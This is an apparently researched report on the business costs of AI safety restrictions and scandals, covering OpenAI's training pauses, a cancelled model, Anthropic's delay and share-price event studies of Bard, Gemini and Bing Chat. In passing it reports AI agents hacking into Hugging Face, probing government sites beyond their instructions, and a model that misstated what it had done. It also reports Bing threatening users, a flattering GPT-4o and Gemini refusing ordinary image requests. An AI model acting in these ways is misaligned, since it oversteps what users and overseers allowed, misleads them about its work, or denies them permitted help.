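By 2026, developers were also holding back models that the public had never used. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in July, after they hacked into Hugging Face, and again in late September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the second pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had overstepped their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

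Days later, OpenAI canceled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than its predecessor in internal tests of honesty and unauthorized behavior, according to a Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. This second fault was closely tied to the model's main selling point. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

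OpenAI caught these faults before release, so they never became a visible alignment failure. The earlier failures may still have influenced its decision to hold the model back. After the GPT-4o affair, the company had promised to let deception block a launch, and here it did so. It had also just spent a summer apologizing for its agents. It's hard to say how much each of these mattered, and OpenAI might have made the same decision anyway.

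In a different sort of case, Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the delay in an essay published on November 30, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

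If so, the delay is a cost of caution rather than of failure. That makes it a useful comparison with OpenAI's pauses, since a six-week delay costs a developer about the same whether the developer chooses it or an embarrassment forces it.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. Under StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that such a public claim, if false, would risk being exposed by someone inside the company. A third, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers from capabilities to safety, which is harder to explain as a normal gap in the schedule.

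### What a restriction costs

Engineering time is the simplest cost for a firm to measure, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI said how many people had worked on its repairs. The closest figure is for Anthropic, which moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. If each of 100 people costs the company $1 million a year, an invented number, six weeks of their time costs about $11.5 million. A leading AI developer can easily afford that, but the progress those people would otherwise have made is probably worth much more than their salaries.

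Lost use is harder to measure from outside. Microsoft (2023) counted over half a billion chats in about the first three months of the new Bing, nearly all of them under some limit. Nobody knows how many there would have been without limits. Microsoft was also admitting people from the waitlist, so usage would have grown even if users disliked the limits. The preview was free, so a lost conversation cost Microsoft little money. The company mainly gave up the chance to find out whether "social entertainment" was a business.

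Use of GPT-4o may have fallen after the rollback because the older version that OpenAI restored was better behaved. People in OpenAI's A/B test had liked the flattering version, so the company should have expected some users to chat a little less without it. OpenAI tracks usage patterns in these tests and could estimate the effect, but it has not published an estimate. A developer that makes this kind of fix loses some popularity, while part of the benefit goes to users who never knew that anything was wrong.

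The advantage given to rivals could be the largest cost, and it is the hardest to estimate because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Microsoft was lucky to limit Bing Chat before Google released Bard to the public, because frustrated users could switch to ChatGPT but not to Bard. OpenAI's rollback was too quick for a rival to gain much from it.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A firm with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it.

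Whether that is the right way to count depends on what the firm does during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used a model of AI progress built by his group, the AI Futures Project. The model's median estimate was that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low. He expected a larger effect from another step Anthropic is trying out, waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. If the company kept doing this as AI progress accelerated, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37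 days.

These forecasts are about capabilities, so they don't show how much a delay costs in sales. A firm's research may barely slow while its product still reaches customers six weeks late. The loss then depends mostly on whether its rivals are delayed too. Suppose a new model would earn $200 million a month for six months, until a rival's better model replaced it. If the rival still launches on schedule, a six-week delay costs the firm about $280 million, because it never recovers those weeks of sales. If the rival is also delayed by six weeks, the firm earns the same money six weeks later, and at a discount rate of 10% the loss is only about $13 million.

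This is one reason developers would rather slow down together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a shared slowdown. Anthropic's delay may also have set it back less than it seemed, since OpenAI had lost time that autumn too. Dearnaley guessed that the two companies had slowed by about the same amount.

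Anthropic's shares were up about 8% at $98.85 on the morning of Amodei's announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh's *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (2026). This is weak evidence that the delay didn't alarm investors, because the price was volatile (it had fallen below the $83 initial offering price the week before) and the essay announcing the delay also contained several other proposals.

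Only a firm that decides to act bears these losses. Microsoft could have left long chats unrestricted, and OpenAI could have kept a model that its test users liked. A developer that ignores its failures saves engineers' time, keeps every feature and launches on schedule, so restrictions alone do little to punish carelessness. They may well still be worthwhile if a quick repair prevents a lawsuit or a larger loss of customers. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted the remark in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), agreed that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term.

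## Share prices after the Bard, Bing and Gemini episodes

The largest losses that journalists have blamed on chatbots are falls in share prices. In February 2023, after Google's chatbot Bard got a fact about a telescope wrong, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion of market value in a day. A year later, it lost nearly as much within a week after Gemini drew Black Nazi soldiers. Share prices move for many reasons, though, so a fall after a scandal may have little to do with the scandal.

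### How an event study works

Event studies, which supplied the earlier figures on fraud and pollution, try to separate the effect of news from everything else that moves a share price. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, traced the method to a 1933 paper in which James Dolley looked at 95 stock splits and counted how often the price rose (57 times) and fell (26 times). Later researchers removed the movement of the overall market and excluded cases where other news came out at the same time.

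The method assumes that investors react quickly and sensibly. If they do, the change in share price just after the news measures how they expect the news to affect the firm's future profits. A researcher can then estimate the damage within days, whereas sales figures might take years to show it.

The work has five steps:

1. **Choose the event window**, meaning the days on which the news could have moved the price. It usually includes the day after the announcement, because some news comes out when the market has closed. A longer window catches slow reactions but lets in more unrelated news.
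2. **Predict the normal return**, which is what the share would have earned without the news. The most common formula is the market model: expected return = α + β × market return. Here β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its average return when the market doesn't move. Researchers estimate both from an earlier period, such as the 120 trading days before the window.
3. **Subtract** the expected return from the actual one to get each day's abnormal return.
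4. **Sum** the abnormal returns over the window.
5. **Compare the sum with the share's usual noise**, the standard deviation of its abnormal returns on ordinary days. Good and bad days partly cancel out, so noise over several days grows only with the square root of their number. Researchers usually want a result about twice as large as the noise before they rule out chance.

In an invented example, a share has an α of zero and a β of 1.2. The market falls 1% on the day of a scandal and rises 0.5% the day after, so the share should fall 1.2% and then rise 0.6%. Instead, it falls 5% and then 1%. The abnormal returns are −3.8% and −1.6%, or −5.4% in total. If daily noise is 1.5%, noise over two days is 1.5% × √2, or about 2.1%. The abnormal fall is about 2.5 times as large, so it is probably not due to chance.

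A researcher who lacks earlier prices can set α to zero and β to one, which makes the expected return equal to the market's. MacKinlay advised using this shortcut only when necessary, because it can bias the result.

Even a fall far outside the usual noise may have some other cause. A textbook chapter, *Event Studies*, gives three conditions for attributing a fall to the event. Investors must not have expected the event, nothing else that affected the price can have happened in the window, and the formula for the normal return must be right. The second condition causes most of the problems in the cases below.

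### The Gemini images

In early February 2024, Google launched a feature in Gemini that could draw people. About three weeks later, its pictures had spread widely on social media. They included Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo (2024). Gemini also refused to draw White people. According to Fox Business' *Google parent company value plummets losing $70 billion after Gemini AI scandal*, Fox News asked for such a picture several times, and Gemini answered that this "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race". Gemini refused one X user's request for a picture of White people, then drew a Black family for the same user.

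Some of Gemini's written answers also caused offense. Gemini gave no verdict on whether Adolf Hitler or Elon Musk had done more harm, and it described the question of whether pedophilia is wrong as "multifaceted".

Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on Thursday, February 22, and on Friday published Raghavan's account of how its precautions had gone wrong, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*. The tuning was meant to make Gemini show a range of people and to prevent violent or sexual images and depictions of real people, which earlier image generators had produced. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any group. He promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but did not promise that Gemini would cause the company no further embarrassment.

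The following Tuesday, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note that some of the responses were "completely unacceptable". He promised better launch processes and more red-teaming, which means trying to make a system misbehave before its release (Michigan Public, 2024).

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said on Monday that he hoped to have the feature back within a few weeks, but it took about six months. In late August Google began to restore it with a newer model, Imagen 3, first for paying customers writing in English. In *New in Gemini*, Google ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any pictures of children.

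### Working the method on Gemini

Alphabet's shares fell 5.4% after the pause, according to Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout*. Its market value went from $1.798 trillion to $1.702 trillion. Over the same days the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 0.3%, and the Nasdaq Composite, which contains more technology firms, fell 0.6%. The Nasdaq is the closer comparison. With the shortcut, the sum is

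abnormal return = −5.4% − (−0.6%) = −4.8%

and 4.8% of $1.798 trillion is about $86 billion.

The formula makes little difference here because the market hardly moved. The loss is about $92 billion measured against the S&P 500, or about $81 billion if Alphabet normally moved one and a half times as much as the Nasdaq.

Noise in the share price matters much more. YCharts' *Alphabet Inc (GOOG)* (2024) lists Alphabet's closing prices for ten trading days in April 2024. The nine daily returns range from −2.6% to +1.4%, with a standard deviation of about 1.4%. This is a rough yardstick, since nine days is a small sample and a proper study would use days before the event and remove the market's movement. The fall that Fox Business reported seems to have built up over four trading days, from Friday to the next Wednesday. The standard deviation over four days is 1.4% × √4, or 2.8%, and the abnormal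 return is only 1.7 times that.

A range of two standard deviations either way runs from a loss of $187 billion to a gain of $14 billion, so these prices are just about compatible with the episode having cost Alphabet nothing.

Most of the fall came on Monday, February 26, and the result for that day is much clearer. Alphabet lost about 4.5% while the main indexes stayed roughly flat, according to *Alphabet, Google's parent company, faces $90 billion market value fall* (Dan-Awoh, 2024). The drop was more than three times the daily noise and was Alphabet's second-largest daily loss in a year. However, picking the worst day after seeing the prices produces "significant" results too often, so an event study should fix its window beforehand.

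It is also odd that most of the fall came on Monday. The pictures had gone viral the week before, and Google had paused the feature on Thursday and apologized on Friday, so investors who react quickly should have sold by then. Yet the other days together account for only about one percentage point of the 5.4% fall. On Monday, Melius Research analyst Ben Reitzes warned that Google might come to look like "an unreliable source for AI" (quoted in Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google's AI offerings*), and Hassabis said the feature would stay off for a while. Neither seems enough by itself to explain an $80 billion loss, but the analyst's note may have persuaded investors to take the previous week's news more seriously.

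Reporters blamed Gemini for the drop and mentioned nothing else that could have hurt Alphabet that day. This is some evidence that no other news affected the share price, but not strong evidence, because reporters look for a reason whenever a well-known company's shares fall, and Gemini was the obvious one.

Alphabet's shares often move more on ordinary business news than they did after the Gemini pause. They fell 11% after the company reported results on January 30, 2024, even though revenue and profit beat forecasts, according to MarketBeat (2024). On April 25, they rose 12% in after-hours trading after it reported its next results. Each move was more than twice as large as the abnormal return after the pause.

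### Why one day's loss has several sizes

Reports of Monday's loss range from $70 billion to $90 billion. Bloomberg wrote "more than $70 billion" when the shares had fallen as much as 4.4% during the day. Dan-Awoh, who credited Forbes, wrote "around $90 billion" for a fall of 4.5%. The difference between the two percentages is too small to explain the $20 billion gap.

The two reported prices are almost certainly for different classes of Alphabet share. One is $137.57 after a 4.4% fall, and the other is $138.75 after a slightly bigger fall. Alphabet lists shares with votes and shares without, and the two classes trade at slightly different prices.

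A fall of 4.4% or 4.5% in a company worth about $1.8 trillion is a loss of $79 billion to $81 billion. "More than $70 billion" is correct but low, and $90 billion looks too high. The number of shares counted could account for part of the gap. Alphabet has a third class of shares, held mostly by its founders, that doesn't trade on the stock exchange, and leaving it out produces a smaller loss. The $96 billion figure that also appeared in headlines covers several days and isn't adjusted for movements in the wider market.

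### Bard's wrong answer

Google announced Bard on Monday, February 6, 2023. In a promotional video, a user asked which discoveries of the James Webb Space Telescope would interest a nine-year-old. Bard answered, among other things, that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but a telescope in Chile had done that in 2004.

Reuters reported the mistake on Wednesday, just before Google presented Bard at an event in Paris. Alphabet's share price dropped from $108 to around $99 by the middle of the trading day (Bove, 2023, *A robot's $100 billion error*). The shares closed down 7.7%, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. On Thursday they fell by as much as another 5.1%, bringing the two-day loss to about $170 billion (Bloomberg, 2023, *Alphabet's $100 Billion Stock Swoon Shows AI Stakes Are Rising*). The shares had fallen only 2.8% after the company's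 disappointing results a few days earlier.

Chance is a poor explanation for this fall. Even if Alphabet's typical daily move was 2% at the time, Wednesday's loss was nearly four times as large. But Bard's wrong answer was not the only news that could have moved the price. Reuters also blamed the Paris event, which it said "failed to dazzle", in a report carried by The EastAfrican as *Alphabet shares dive after Google's chatbot gives incorrect answer* (2023). Microsoft had presented its new Bing the day before. Some investors may have sold because Google's product looked worse than Microsoft's, and they might have done so even if Bard had answered the astronomy question correctly.

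### Microsoft's share price during the Bing Chat stories

Microsoft's chatbot soon began threatening and insulting people, with little visible effect on the company's share price. The table gives returns calculated from the University of Maryland's weekly post *2023 YTD percentage Returns of 5 Largest U.S. Stocks (Saturday, February 4)* (2023) and the posts in the same series for February 18, February 25 and April 1.

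| Period in 2023 | Alphabet | Microsoft | Nasdaq |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 4 to 18: Bard and Bing launches, first hostile chats | −10.0% | −0.1% | −1.8% |
| February 18 to 25: the week after Microsoft limited chats | −5.5% | −3.4% | −3.3% |
| February 25 to April 1 | +16.4% | +15.7% | +7.3% |

In the first fortnight, Alphabet's shares did 8.2 percentage points worse than the Nasdaq, a difference of about $111 billion, while Microsoft's did 1.7 points better. The following week, when Bing's strange conversations were still in the news, Microsoft's shares fell almost exactly as much as the index.

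The scandal may still have cost Microsoft something. The shares rose 4.2% on the day of the launch but had lost that gain by February 17. Investors may have lost some of their early excitement, or they may have disliked what they read about the chatbot. Fortnightly figures can't separate the two explanations. If Microsoft's shares were about as noisy as Alphabet's, the noise over ten trading days would be about 4.4%, enough to hide a 2% loss. Microsoft was then worth $1.93 trillion, so a 2% loss would have been nearly $40 billion. An event study of a very large company can therefore miss a loss many times greater than anything the company spent on repairs.

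### Misbehavior, or the fear of losing the race

Bard's factual error about a telescope cost Alphabet far more in market value than Bing's threats to users cost Microsoft. This difference makes more sense if investors were judging who would win the market for AI search than if they were punishing bad behavior.

Microsoft's launch demonstration of Bing also contained factual errors. *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) reports that the independent researcher Dmitri Brereton found Bing had misstated figures from the accounts of the clothing company Gap. It gave an adjusted operating margin of 5.9% instead of 3.9%, and predicted growing sales where Gap expected a decline. A person who trusted those numbers could lose money, which is hardly true of Bard's mistake, yet Microsoft's shares did not fall anything like as much as Alphabet's. The comparison isn't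 perfect, since Brereton's findings came out about a week after the demonstration, while the news about Bard broke within hours of a major event.

The analysts who spoke to Reuters talked mostly about competition. Gil Luria of DA Davidson said that Google seemed to have "fallen asleep" on putting AI into its search engine, and that trying to catch up had led to a rushed announcement and an embarrassing mistake. King Lip of Baker Avenue Wealth Management said people were starting to ask whether Microsoft could threaten Google's main business, though he thought the worry might be overblown because Bing was still far behind. Microsoft's shares rose 3% on the day of the fall, according to Michigan Public's *Google shares drop $100 billion*, which suggests that investors had not lost confidence in chatbots generally.

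Google also had much more to lose than Microsoft. In the last quarter of 2023, search and related advertising brought in $48 billion of Alphabet's $86 billion in revenue, and MarketBeat put Bing's market share at 9%. If losing its lead in search would halve Alphabet's value (an invented figure), an abnormal return of −8.2% would mean that investors had raised the probability of that loss by about 16 percentage points. A rude chatbot could not do comparable damage to Microsoft, which earned little from search and could only gain ground.

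The Gemini episode fits this account less well. Reitzes thought that AI was about to change how people search, and that rivals would benefit more if many users began to worry about "Google's hallucinations and bias". By this argument, misbehavior is one way to lose the race. The argument is also close to Klein and Leffler's mechanism, in which a seller suffers because disappointed buyers go elsewhere. Gemini is therefore better evidence than Bard for a real penalty on misbehavior, although the price data are weaker.

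Alphabet's shares have also fallen without a product failure. On June 22, 2026, they dropped about 5% after two prominent researchers left for rivals. One was Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of the Gemini models, who went to OpenAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals*. The percentage drop was about the same as on the Monday of the Gemini scandal. Reports again differ on the dollar loss, which IBTimes UK put at $264 billion and Parameter at $225 billion.

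Both explanations involve a reputational penalty, since in both cases investors expect less of the firm. But a firm should test more if it loses value because its chatbot misbehaved, and release sooner if it loses value because it seems slow, even if this makes mistakes more likely.

Before Bard, Google had been more cautious than Microsoft. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said after the share price fell that the risk of wrong or toxic answers had made the company hesitate to announce a rival to ChatGPT. Employees complained that Google had then rushed the announcement to get ahead of Microsoft's. Google did have outside testers try Bard before its public release, but Pichai had announced that plan two days before Reuters reported the mistake, so the testing doesn't show that the embarrassment made Google more careful. Executives who watched Alphabet lose $100 billion in market value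 while Microsoft's shares rose are unlikely to have wanted to move more slowly as a result.

### Whether the losses lasted

Alphabet's share price had almost recovered from the Bard episode within two months. It was up 18.8% for the year just before the announcement, 1.0% on February 25 and 17.6% on April 1. Microsoft's gain for the year had meanwhile risen from 7.7% to 20.2%, so Alphabet had not regained its position relative to its rival.

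Alphabet's shares recovered faster from the Gemini episode. Before the Monday fall, its voting shares were at about $144. They reached their lowest close of the year, $131.40, on March 6 and ended the month at $150.93, according to Convex Trade's *Alphabet (GOOGL) in 2024*. By May, Alphabet was up 20% to 26% for the year, about twice as much as Microsoft (Kass, 2024, *7 Largest Stocks by Market Capitalization and YTD*). The shares finished 2024 at $189.30.

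Alphabet's largest share price falls since then have had little to do with chatbot scandals. In February 2025 the shares lost 17%, or more than $300 billion in market value, because of weak revenue and worries about the economy, according to The Motley Fool's *Why Alphabet stock fell 17% in February* (2025). Investors had feared in 2023 that Google was doing too little with AI, but by July 2026 they were worried about how much it was spending, Fortune (2026) reported. The shares dropped more than 7% in a day that month, after Alphabet had raised its planned investment for the year to as much as $205 billion.

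In between, Google caught up. When it released Gemini 3 in November 2025, admirers called the model state of the art, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost as much as $250 billion in market value in one morning (Lichtenberg, *Markets wipe $250 billion off Nvidia as they digest Google's revenge*, 2025). Alphabet's shares reached a record $408.61 on May 18, 2026 (INDmoney, *Google Stock Down 10%*, 2026), nearly three times their price before the Gemini fall.

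A recovery doesn't prove that the original loss was temporary. Investors may have overreacted in February 2024 and then corrected themselves, or the pictures may have done permanent damage that later successes outweighed. In the second case, the record price would have been about $429 if the pictures had never appeared. An event study can't distinguish between these explanations, because daily noise of 1.4% accumulates to about 22% over a year of trading, which is too much to detect a lasting loss of 5%.

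Business results are a better guide over such a long period. Reitzes had worried that users would lose trust in Google and take their searches elsewhere. By June 2026 Alphabet's revenue was growing at its fastest rate since 2022. Cloud computing supplied part of that growth, but Alphabet would be unlikely to grow that fast if users were leaving in large numbers over the Gemini images in 2024.

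## What studies of many AI incidents find

A large sample of incidents can reveal an effect too small to see in one, because the noise in different share prices partly cancels out. Over the four days after Google paused Gemini's pictures of people, the noise in Alphabet's shares was about 2.8%. If a researcher averages 100 unrelated, equally noisy incidents, the noise in the average falls to 2.8% ÷ √100, or 0.28%, so an average loss of 0.6% would stand out. The few studies that have tried this with AI failures mostly find losses, but the studies are small and some of their results are hard to believe.

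### Share prices after AI failures

Song, Deng and Wang (2024) studied 120 AI service failures at listed companies and found that share prices fell on average. The losses were larger at small firms and in recent years. Failures of accuracy cost the most, followed by failures of safety, privacy and fairness.

This order roughly fits the older evidence on fraud and pollution, since wrong answers mostly harm customers and unfair systems often harm outsiders. But the order is much less certain than the overall average. Suppose each of the four types had 30 cases, daily noise was 2% and the event window was three days. The noise would be about 0.3% in the average of all 120 cases, but about 0.9% in the difference between two types. Two types would have to differ by almost 2 percentage points before a researcher could rule out chance.

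Small firms may lose a larger percentage of their value because they often have few products besides the one that failed. Alphabet has many other products, so its percentage loss should usually be smaller, though it can still lose more money. A 0.5% fall costs a $2 trillion company $10 billion, while a 5% fall costs a $1 billion company $50 million.

Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024) studied five American financial firms in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* and found an average short-term loss of 21.04% after AI incidents. That is nearly three times Alphabet's percentage loss on the day of Bard's mistake.

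An average of five can depend almost entirely on one firm. If four had each lost 5%, the fifth would have had to lose 85% to produce this result. All five may instead have lost about a fifth of their value, but when a bank's shares fall that far, the bank usually has problems much bigger than a faulty algorithm. Durongkadej and colleagues also found that firms with AI incidents had a higher risk of bankruptcy and weaker cash flow than firms without them. They present this as a further effect of the incidents, but the firms could equally have been in trouble already, in which case other bad news may explain much of the fall.

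They also found a spillover to the financial industry as a whole, whose shares fell 0.13% over three days. An industry's shares often move by more than that for no obvious reason.

### A warning from cyberattacks

Economists have studied share prices after cyberattacks for about 20 years. These attacks resemble AI failures in some ways, since a technical weakness suddenly becomes public and investors must guess how much customers will care. For a long time, most studies found that attacks reduce a firm's value. Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues (2024), in *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity*, found a similar average loss but showed that it might be due to chance.

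One study narrowed 106,248 news headlines down to 167 incidents at 73 North American firms between 2012 and 2022. The average abnormal return over three days was −0.89%. Losses totaled $277 billion, an average of about $1.7 billion per incident. The median loss was $123 million, so a few very large companies account for most of the total.

The average loss was 1.95 times its estimated noise, just under the usual significance threshold of 2. (The uncorrected significance reported in the paper's introduction is much stronger than its table supports.) That ratio is reliable only if the noise estimate is right, and the simplest way of estimating the noise makes two questionable assumptions.

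One assumption is that the incidents are independent. If ten technology firms suffer attacks on a day when all technology shares fall, they provide something closer to one piece of evidence than ten. The correction multiplies the noise in the average by

√(1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of firms and r is the average correlation between their abnormal returns. Even a weak correlation matters in a big sample. With 100 firms and a correlation of 0.1, the noise is 3.3 times as large as it would be if the firms were independent.

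The simple method also assumes that shares are no more volatile around an attack than on ordinary days. But investors may ignore one attack and panic about another, so returns vary more than usual. The correction estimates noise from how widely returns differ between firms around the attacks. It also divides each abnormal return by that share's normal noise, so that a few volatile shares don't dominate the average.

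After both corrections, the ratio fell from 1.95 to 0.16. The estimated loss was still 0.89%, but Celeny and colleagues could no longer distinguish it from zero.

The −0.89% figure comes from their crudest benchmark, which ignores how the rest of the market moved. A better one removes movements in the overall market and those common to small companies' stocks or to cheap stocks. With that benchmark, the average was −0.74%, and the ratio fell from 1.86 to 0.70.

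The correction for correlation may be too strict, because its formula suits firms that all receive bad news at the same time, and these incidents happened over a decade. But the result doesn't depend only on that correction. In a subset of 126 incidents with the better benchmark, the ratio was 2.10 after correcting for correlation alone and 1.23 after also allowing for the extra volatility. Leaving out the correlation term would raise the ratio to between 1.5 and 2, which is borderline.

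Data breaches were the only type of incident with a statistically significant loss, at about 1.3%. But the researchers tested ten types, and at their loosest significance threshold (10%), about one would pass by chance even if none had any effect.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, came to a different conclusion about the same period. In their larger sample of 776 attacks, American firms lost an average of $309 million on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. Losses were greater when the attack was severe or when major outlets such as CNN and the Financial Times covered it. It's not clear how much the coverage itself added to the losses, since major outlets choose the worst attacks to report.

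They also found that firms lost more from their first attack than from later ones, and that firms with stronger data privacy systems lost more than firms with weaker ones. Both results suggest that markets may not reward caution. Investors may punish an unexpected failure more than a bad record. If they treat AI developers the same way, a careful firm could lose more from its first scandal than a careless firm loses from a later one.

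### When the benchmark moves too

A spillover can also distort the measured loss. An event study assumes that the news about a firm didn't move the index used to predict its return. If the news did move the index, the study can overstate or understate the loss, as Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) explain in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions*.

When Intel announced delays to its next generation of chips in July 2020, its shares fell sharply and those of its rival AMD rose. AMD's gain would have raised an industry index that included it, so the method, which uses the index to predict Intel's return, would have predicted too high a return and overstated Intel's loss. If bad news about one firm hurts its rivals instead, the index falls and the method understates the loss.

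A hypothetical AI developer's shares fall 5% because of a scandal, on a day with no other news. They normally move 1.2 times as much as the index.

| Effect on rivals | Index | Predicted return | Measured abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | −5.0% |
| Customers lose trust in all chatbots | −0.5% | −0.6% | −4.4% |
| Customers switch to rivals | +0.5% | +0.6% | −5.6% |

The method understates a firm's loss most when the scandal harms the whole industry, because the index falls too. A very large firm can also pull down the index itself. If it makes up a tenth of the index, a 5% fall in its shares lowers the index by 0.5%. The Nasdaq, the benchmark for Gemini in the previous section, includes Alphabet, so the true abnormal loss that week was probably slightly larger than 4.8%.

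Johannesson and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation without the affected rivals, trying other indexes, or looking at prices within the day. Choosing which rivals to leave out is difficult in AI, because news about AI can move shares in different businesses. For example, shares in the publishers Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer fell when Anthropic released a tool for legal work in February 2026.

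Spillovers also make firms' returns move together, which is one reason for the correction used in the cyberattack study. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a later version of that study by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, cites evidence that an attack on one firm increases uncertainty about its rivals. It still found no significant average loss.

### Which risks firms tell investors about

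Companies listed on American exchanges must tell investors about their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They do this in the risk factors section of their securities filings, which offers another way to see which AI failures firms expect to cost them money.

The share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) cite these figures and ask whether the warnings match the harm that AI has done.

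The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. AI models sorted the incidents and the risk warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and their labels agreed closely with a human's on samples of 100. The researchers could compare 1,901 incidents with the company's filings from before and after, and they checked whether those filings listed that type of risk.

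In half of the cases (950), the firm listed the risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In 845 cases it listed the risk both times. It added the risk only afterwards in 99 cases and removed it in seven.

The kind of harm made a large difference. In a system failure, the system breaks down, gives false information or has a security flaw. Social system harms include disinformation, damage to news media and the concentration of power. The table also shows discrimination and toxic content that affect whole groups or society.

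| Kind of harm | Incidents | Risk type disclosed, all years | Earlier years | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 796 | 67% | 39% (2016–19) | 81% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 203 | 40% | 15% (before 2024) | 97% |
| Social system harms | 169 | 2% | 1% (before 2024) | 4% |

Two Alphabet incidents from November 2024 illustrate the gap. Gemini told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet's filings warned of the first kind of harm but not the second.

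The gap appears within individual companies, so differences in how much companies disclose don't explain it. Alphabet had warned about the type of risk involved before 66% of its system failures and before none of its social system harms. Microsoft's figures were 60% and zero. Across the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident, the gap was 52 percentage points.

The breadth of the categories matters more. With 7 broad types instead of 24, the share of social system harms covered rose from 2% to 42%. A warning about inaccurate chatbot answers, for example, then counted as a warning about damage to public information. System failures were still covered more often, at 67%, but the gap was much smaller. The 2% figure therefore shows that firms rarely name these harms specifically, even if they mention something related.

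The warnings can be vague. In January 2023, Microsoft told investors that "AI algorithms may be flawed", and the study counts this as a warning about the false answers Bing Chat gave in long conversations. The same sentence had appeared in Microsoft's annual report in August 2018. In a sample of 94 incidents that firms had supposedly warned about, nearly half of the warnings were this general, and another five or so didn't describe the harm at all.

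### What the filings say about cost

Allmendinger and colleagues think that companies report a harm in their filings once somebody can make them pay for it. The victims of discrimination or a privacy violation can complain, sue or stop using the product. Disinformation harms the public as a whole, so individuals rarely have a claim.

The growth in warnings about discrimination and toxic content is good evidence that firms can come to see a new kind of harm as a financial risk. It is also the most relevant result for chatbot scandals, which include racist posts and offensive pictures. Firms seem slower to recognize the risk of users relying too heavily on chatbots, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update was closer to this kind of harm. Tesla warns investors that drivers may rely too much on its driver assistance, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap disclose little about the equivalent risks of their chatbots.

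However, the study measures disclosures, not costs. A missing warning may mean that the harm cost the company nothing, or that the company paid for it and didn't tell investors. A large company can also lose a lot of money without the loss being material for a company its size. Amazon had listed the relevant risk in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of 72.

A company's own AI incidents also seem to have little influence on the risks it discloses. The researchers found 972 cases of a company starting to warn about a new type of AI risk. Only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company, while 27% came in the first quarter of 2024, which the researchers count as the first annual-report season after ChatGPT's release. Firms probably added many of these warnings because AI had become a prominent topic and their lawyers wanted protection. After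 American regulators issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, firms similarly began to list that risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it, and the warnings became less predictive of breaches.

Companies rarely mention a particular incident in their securities filings. They reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents there, or 1.7%. That count would not include Google's blog post explaining the Gemini pictures.

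Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, found much the same with a different method. They searched for 307 incidents at 21 listed companies in the filings each company made in the 12 months after the incident. The companies specifically disclosed four incidents (1.3%), and for three more they reported only a lawsuit or other legal consequence. The filings contained general warnings about AI for 278 of the incidents, but only 84 of those warnings matched both the technology and the harm.

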